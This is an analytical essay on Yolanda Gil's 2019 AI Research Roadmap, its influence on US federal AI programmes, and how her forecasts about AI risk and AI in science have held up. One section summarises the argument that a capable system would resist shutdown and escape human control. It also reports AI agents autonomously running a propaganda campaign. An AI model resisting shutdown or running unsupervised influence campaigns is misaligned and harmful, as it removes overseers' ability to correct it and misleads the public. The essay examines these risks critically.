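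The history of speech recognition supports her case better than the comparison with the genome project and LIGO. Those two projects each had a definite target, a sequence to read or a wave to detect, and their sponsors could tell when they had succeeded. The Roadmap covered dozens of topics and had no such target. The comparison also uses only projects that worked, so it cannot show how often large scientific programmes disappoint.

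The roadmap is open to the objection that a research community was asking for its own funding. Most of the participants worked at universities, and the largest recommendations would have paid for university faculty, students and equipment. NSF, which supported the exercise, would probably have run some of the resulting programmes. Such a panel was unlikely to conclude that AI research needed less money, or that another science deserved it more. Opening the draft to comment did little to correct this, because CCC sought comments mainly from the same community.

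Self-interest does not make the argument wrong, though, and few people outside the field could have judged what the research required. Gil and Selman predicted that industrial innovation would be limited without answers to foundational questions, which they expected to come mainly from universities. This was too pessimistic about industry, since companies produced most of the leading AI systems of the next seven years, with private investment far beyond anything in the Roadmap. Gil and Selman were right, however, that universities could not match the companies' data and computing power, and that gap has since grown. Public funding is now easier to justify as a way to keep independent researchers in the field than as a condition for progress.

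### What followed in Washington

On 11 February 2019, two weeks after the town hall, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. It directed federal agencies to prioritise AI research, improve access to computing and data, and train workers. These aims overlap with the Roadmap's, but CCC had not yet published even a draft summary. If anything, the order influenced the Roadmap. In May, Wright presented the draft as a way to inform the federal investments that the order had made a priority. President Biden later left the order in place.

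The revised strategic plan came out on 21 June 2019, more than six weeks before the final Roadmap. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) noted that the plan drew on replies to the government's request for comments, including its own. The National Science and Technology Council thanked universities, nonprofits and companies for their input in its online summary of the plan, but did not name the Roadmap. That October, NSF (2019) wrote that "visioning activities in the scientific community" had informed the revision, which could well refer to the Roadmap's workshops and drafts. But NSF later used the same words about the plan's 2023 replacement, so the phrase is weak evidence that Gil's project influenced the 2019 version.

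The Roadmap is more clearly linked to NSF's National AI Research Institutes. NSF invited the first proposals on 8 October 2019, two months after the Roadmap came out, with support from four other federal departments. UC Davis' *NSF news* reproduces the emails in which two NSF officials announced the programme. Erwin Gianchandani, acting head of the computing directorate, wrote that it came "on the heels of a recent community visioning effort for AI research". Kautz, who had helped CCC to coordinate the Roadmap, thanked the scientific community for helping to "shape and realize this vision". Neither named the Roadmap, but they almost certainly meant it, and Douglas reported that NSF's call for proposals cited it. This is good evidence that the Roadmap influenced the programme, but it was not necessarily the only cause, since Gianchandani also mentioned the executive order and the revised plan.

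The institutes were much smaller than the centres Gil and Selman had proposed. Each could receive up to $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year, a twenty-fifth of a centre's annual budget in the Roadmap. Wright (2019), in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, called them "considerably less ambitious" and attributed this to the budget, but hoped they might be a "down-payment". The awards were generous by NSF's standards, and Kautz said they were twice the size of his directorate's Expeditions grants. The first six themes included trustworthy AI, which covered reliability and explanation, two concerns of the self-aware learning workshop.

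NSF announced the first institutes in August 2020, just after Gil's term ended. Wright (2020), in *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*, noted that the Roadmap had recommended national centres. In 2025 NSF, with Capital One and Intel, committed $100 million to five institutes and a central hub. AIVO, which connects the institutes, counted 18 of them in 2022 and 29 after the 2025 awards. Even if all 29 had received a full $20 million, the total would be $580 million before renewals, while a single Roadmap centre would have cost $1 billion over ten years.

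Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence bill that became law in January 2021. The Act provides a legal basis for coordinating federal AI research through a ten-year initiative, due to run until 2031. Wright (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, wrote that CCC and its parent body gave "significant input" to the policymakers who drafted the Act. This is CCC's description of its own influence, and the Roadmap was at most part of that input.

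The Act also called for a task force on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. NSF and the White House named its members in June 2021. NSF opened a pilot of the resource in January 2024 and in 2025 began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version. The resource closely resembles the Roadmap's open platforms, but the evidence for a connection is again CCC's account of its part in drafting the Act.

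## What Gil said about AI's dangers and pace, and how it has held up

In September 2019, six weeks after the Roadmap came out, Dawson asked Gil whether people were right to worry about AI. Gil said she was concerned first about "the humans who deploy and operate AI systems", ahead of the systems themselves. She said many organisations were using AI without a safety engineering stage, which means working out before a system goes into service how it could fail and whom the failure would hurt. She wanted far more investment in that work and repeated the Roadmap's call for new degrees and careers in it.

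Dawson also asked Gil what the greatest myth about AI was. She said people credit AI with intelligence "very generously" and begin to imagine that a system understands them when it says hello. She advised users to think critically about what a system can really do at the time.

The two answers are related because an operator's false beliefs about a system can be dangerous even when the software works as its makers intended. For example, a hospital that overrates a diagnostic system will rely on it for patients the system cannot handle.

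### The case for watching the operators

The Roadmap gives an example of harm that starts with a person. In a 2016 experiment on Twitter, AI sent spearphishing messages, which are tailored to trick a particular target. Gil and Selman reported that 34 percent of the targets responded, compared with 38 percent for a human attacker, but the software reached almost eight times as many people in the same time.

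AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel that included Gil, described later cases. Researchers took a system meant to avoid toxic molecules, reversed a sign in it, and got highly toxic ones. A man who bombed a Tesla Cybertruck had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In all these cases the software followed someone's instructions. Focusing on operators is also practical, because the law can already hold people and organisations responsible for what they do with a tool.

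The danger also depends on how AI is used, as Gil was still arguing in July 2026. She told Ballon (2026), in *AI in 2026*, that a medical device, a tutoring chatbot and an autonomous vehicle carry very different risks. She therefore wanted "smarter regulation", not necessarily more of it, and pointed out that nuclear plants and aircraft autopilots already have different rules. Regulating by use suits products built for one purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which may both tutor a child and advise an investor.

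Her complaint about missing safety work has held up well. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of data on AI, found that almost all leading developers publish their models' results on capability tests, but their reporting on safety and fairness is patchy. Documented AI incidents rose to 362, from 233 in 2024. Gil co-chairs the Index, so it is not independent evidence that she was right. The incident total also does not separate incidents that began with a reckless operator from those that began with a system that misbehaved.

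### When the operator is not to blame

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the 2025 panel's chapter on ethics and safety, described a danger that can arise without a careless or malicious operator. It begins with goal misspecification, where the goal people write down differs from the one they intend. The 2016 federal plan had listed this problem as a research need. Conitzer and Russell compare it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Staying on and gaining resources help a capable system pursue any objective, so it would tend to resist a shutdown. If it were also more capable than people, they could not stop it. Alan Turing reached the same conclusion in 1951, writing that people should expect machines "to take control", so the argument was available to Gil in 2019.

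This argument depends partly on whether real systems pursue an objective so single-mindedly. Language models do not obviously do so, and Conitzer and Russell acknowledged that developers can now guide them with ordinary English sentences, such as by telling them to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Most researchers would have laughed at that idea five years earlier. But they also called current alignment methods extremely brittle. A method that usually works may be good enough for a chatbot, but it is a poor guarantee for a system that acts on its own.

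In 2026, researchers at Gil's own institute found that groups of AI agents, programs that plan and act for themselves, can run a propaganda campaign without human direction (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). Ballon illustrated the finding with a scenario in which a small cluster of agents floods social media two weeks before an election. The agents agree on a message and amplify one another's posts until a fringe view looks like a popular movement.

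Somebody would still have to want the propaganda and launch the agents, which fits Gil's view, and the study does not show agents defying anyone. After the launch, however, no person needs to approve a post or choose a tactic, so there are fewer chances for the operator to notice a problem or for anyone else to catch the operator. Gil's order of concern was reasonable for the voice assistants and image classifiers of 2019, which did little without a person at each step. It is much less reasonable for agents that work unsupervised, because even a well-meaning operator may not know what the agents are doing.

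Gil's own emphasis has shifted somewhat. She told Ballon in July 2026 that the field was getting better at building powerful systems than at understanding their risks and putting safeguards in place, and she called this one of its biggest challenges. That criticizes how AI is developed as well as how people use it. She then said that public worries about security, misinformation, safety, privacy and governance were real. She did not mention systems that resist human control, and she described herself as "absolutely optimistic".

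Gil's warning about overrating AI has held up only in part. An AI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model in the 2026 Index read analog clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time. Assuming that a system that can do the first can also do the second is the mistake Gil described. Her statement that such systems "didn't really understand anything", however, is a poor guide to what they can now do. Whether a model understands a proof is open to dispute, but an operator who underrates the model may leave it with too much access and too little supervision.

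### The presidential address of 2020

On 9 February 2020, at AAAI's conference in New York, Gil devoted her presidential address to whether AI will write scientific papers. *Will AI write scientific papers in the future?*, the version AI Magazine later printed, starts with the failings of human scientists, who omit data by mistake, describe their methods badly and leave plausible hypotheses out of their papers. She argued that AI could make science more systematic if it knew enough about how scientists work.

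Much of her evidence came from workflows. A workflow is a plan for an analysis that lists each step, its input data and its results. Gil's software, WINGS, attaches rules to the steps, such as a genetics rule that two linked steps must use the same reference genome. A step can be abstract, such as "search for peptides", and the software can then try several algorithms for it and compare the results. Each run leaves a record of how its results were produced. With a library of such workflows, Gil's team reproduced the significant results of several population genetics papers whose original data they could get.

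A second system, DISK, uses workflows to test hypotheses. It works in five stages:

1. A scientist enters a hypothesis, for example that a certain protein is present in a type of cancer.
2. DISK looks up a "line of inquiry", in which scientists have specified the data and methods that suit this kind of question.
3. It retrieves the data from public repositories and runs the workflows.
4. It combines the results and states how confident it is in the hypothesis.
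5. It may suggest a revision, such as that the cancer contains a mutant form of the protein.

DISK can repeat the analysis whenever new data arrive. Gil contrasted this with published papers, which scientists treat as final even if later data would change the findings.

Her main test used a 2014 study of colon and rectal cancer by Bing Zhang and colleagues, who had discovered a fifth subtype of colon cancer by analysing the proteins in patients' tumours. DISK found the same subtype, but the peptides (protein fragments) and proteins it detected in each tumour differed from the published intermediate results by 10 percent. Gil's team asked the original researchers why and learned of several filters that the paper had not mentioned. Adding the filters halved the difference.

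The team then tried other ways of searching for peptides and found a 35 percent difference in the proteins identified. Some methods missed key proteins. Gil found this alarming because papers in the field typically use a single search method. After the team added samples collected since 2014, the software still produced five subtypes, but it sorted the patients a little differently, and Gil could not be sure they were the same five.

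This is stronger evidence of weaknesses in human papers than of AI's readiness to write them. People had written the workflows and lines of inquiry that DISK followed. Reproducing the study took the team a long time, even though the data were public and the paper had a long appendix. No system could have learned about the missing filters from the paper.

Gil accepted that a true research partner would need to do far more than DISK could, and she listed seven principles for designing one. Under her ethics principle, a system would recognise its limits and convey its uncertainty. Under other principles, it would seek out knowledge on its own initiative and connect to online services, sensors and people to gain new capabilities. Those traits would be valuable in a laboratory, but they would also make the system's behaviour harder for its operator to foresee, a drawback Gil did not discuss in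 the address.

### Her dates and the science of 2026

AIhub's *Will AI write the scientific papers of the future?* (2020) reports the dates Gil gave when she delivered the talk. On the current path, she could see AI reproducing articles by 2030, acting as a research assistant by 2035 and being a co-author by 2040.

The printed address gives no dates and lists four stages, with AI as a "partner" between assistant and co-author. According to AIhub, Gil said on stage that she did not know whether AI would write papers. In print she expected that it would, though she added that human error had led to the discovery of penicillin. AIhub also attached the cancer study's 10 percent figure to one peptide result, while Gil applied it in print to peptides and proteins generally.

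Gil still included the dates in her slides for *Towards AI Scientists* (Gil 2022), a talk from 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She also added milestones that are easier to check.

| Year | Stage | Milestones added in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | AI produces complex new analyses from open data; it notices gaps in its knowledge and reads papers to fill them |
| 2030 | Reproducing articles | AI reproduces the results of 80% of the articles in a journal; it generates and tests sophisticated hypotheses about physical phenomena |
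| 2035 | Research assistant | AI compares papers and their merits; it designs an experiment and discusses it |
| 2040 | Co-author | AI formulates research questions and makes novel contributions in some field; it teaches advanced theories to students |

A later stage, "AI as investigator", is apparently set for 2045.

Gil had predicted that AI research assistants would compare papers and propose experiments in 2035. Language models already do both, about nine years early. Gil and her co-chair Raymond Perrault wrote in their introduction to the 2026 Index that AI in science had gone from speeding up single steps to attempting to replace entire workflows. Stanford HAI reported that a fairly small model trained on proteins had beaten the previous leading methods on a standard test, and that the best general models outperformed human chemists on average on another test.

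Reproducing articles, which Gil expected AI to do first, is proving harder. The leading models in the Index scored below 20 percent on replicating astrophysics research. Those scores predate April 2026 and models have improved since, so AI could still meet or beat her target of reproducing 80 percent of a journal's articles by 2030. Part of the obstacle is that even a better model can't recover filters that authors leave out of their papers, as Zhang and colleagues did.

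According to AIhub's *#AAAI2026 invited talk* (2026), whose page also carries later news, Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. This meets the half of Gil's 2040 milestone that called for novel contributions, about fourteen years early. The other half was for AI to formulate the research question, which did not happen here because the question was Riemann's.

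The last stage arrived before the first because mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. A computer can check a proof line by line, and the argument needs no samples or instruments. Gil's problems are less well defined. In her talk at AAAI's 2026 conference, she discussed geologists and climate scientists who cannot agree on terms, and AIhub noted that such work lacks clear data and a clear criterion of success. Researchers had also told her that they prefer proven methods to ones an AI model has put together, partly because results are easier to publish when everyone understands the method. The Riemann proof will test that preference, since AIhub described it in a headline as one "no human can read".

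Gil's dates were probably too late because she had a slow method in mind. WINGS and DISK depend on people describing each field's methods and data in a form that software can use, whereas language models learned much of this knowledge from text. Gil still told the 2026 conference that AI depends critically on knowledge, and urged young researchers to build systems that capture and preserve it. The cancer study is a good argument for her position, because a language model could not have learned its undocumented filters from text.

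### General intelligence and the 2025 survey

The Roadmap's forecast about general intelligence is a single sentence in its introduction. Gil and Selman wrote that no AI system of 2019 had general intelligent capabilities, and that AI would still be "far from having" them after 20 years of the research they proposed. They gave no argument for the forecast and no way to test it. They wrote the passage to stop readers from assuming that a system with one intelligent ability has all the others.

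The same passage offers a rough yardstick by quoting a list of the abilities that made human intelligence unmatched in versatility: reasoning, achieving goals, using language, responding to the senses, proving theorems, playing difficult games, summarising information, making art and music, and writing histories. By 2026 AI could do all of these to some degree, and several of them better than most people. It still fell short in reliability and in the physical world, where robots succeeded at only 12 percent of household tasks in the 2026 Index. If general intelligence means the full range of intellectual tasks, the failures at housework matter little. The forecast runs until 2039, but "far" already looks wrong. Leaders of several AI companies expect general intelligence within a few years, though they also have a financial interest in persuading investors.

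Years later, many researchers shared the scepticism expressed in the Roadmap. As AAAI's president, Rossi chose 24 researchers, including Gil, Selman, Dietterich and Kambhampati, for the panel that produced the 2025 report. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed the AAAI community. Of the 475 people who replied, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

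In the result that drew most attention, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. That figure may describe only those who chose the questions on general intelligence, because respondents could choose their topics. Only about 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. The group also leaned towards older methods. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

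Whether the survey answers have held up also depends on the question's wording. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* took the question to be about adding computing power and data to existing models. Since the survey, companies have done that and have also improved how they train models to reason through a problem before answering. Someone who answered "unlikely" can therefore say that scaling alone was never tested.

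However, the survey is now outdated as a guide to how far AI would get. The 2026 Index concluded that AI capability was accelerating. Agents' success rate on a test of ordinary computer tasks had risen from 12 percent to about 66 percent, and several models matched or exceeded human experts on doctoral-level science questions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed seven months later.

In their summary in the Index, Gil and Perrault wrote that AI is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt". Gil did not revisit the Roadmap's forecast or give a date for general intelligence, either there or in her July interview. She told Ballon only that if people develop AI responsibly, it will improve the world in ways nobody can yet imagine, and that she expects this within our lifetimes.
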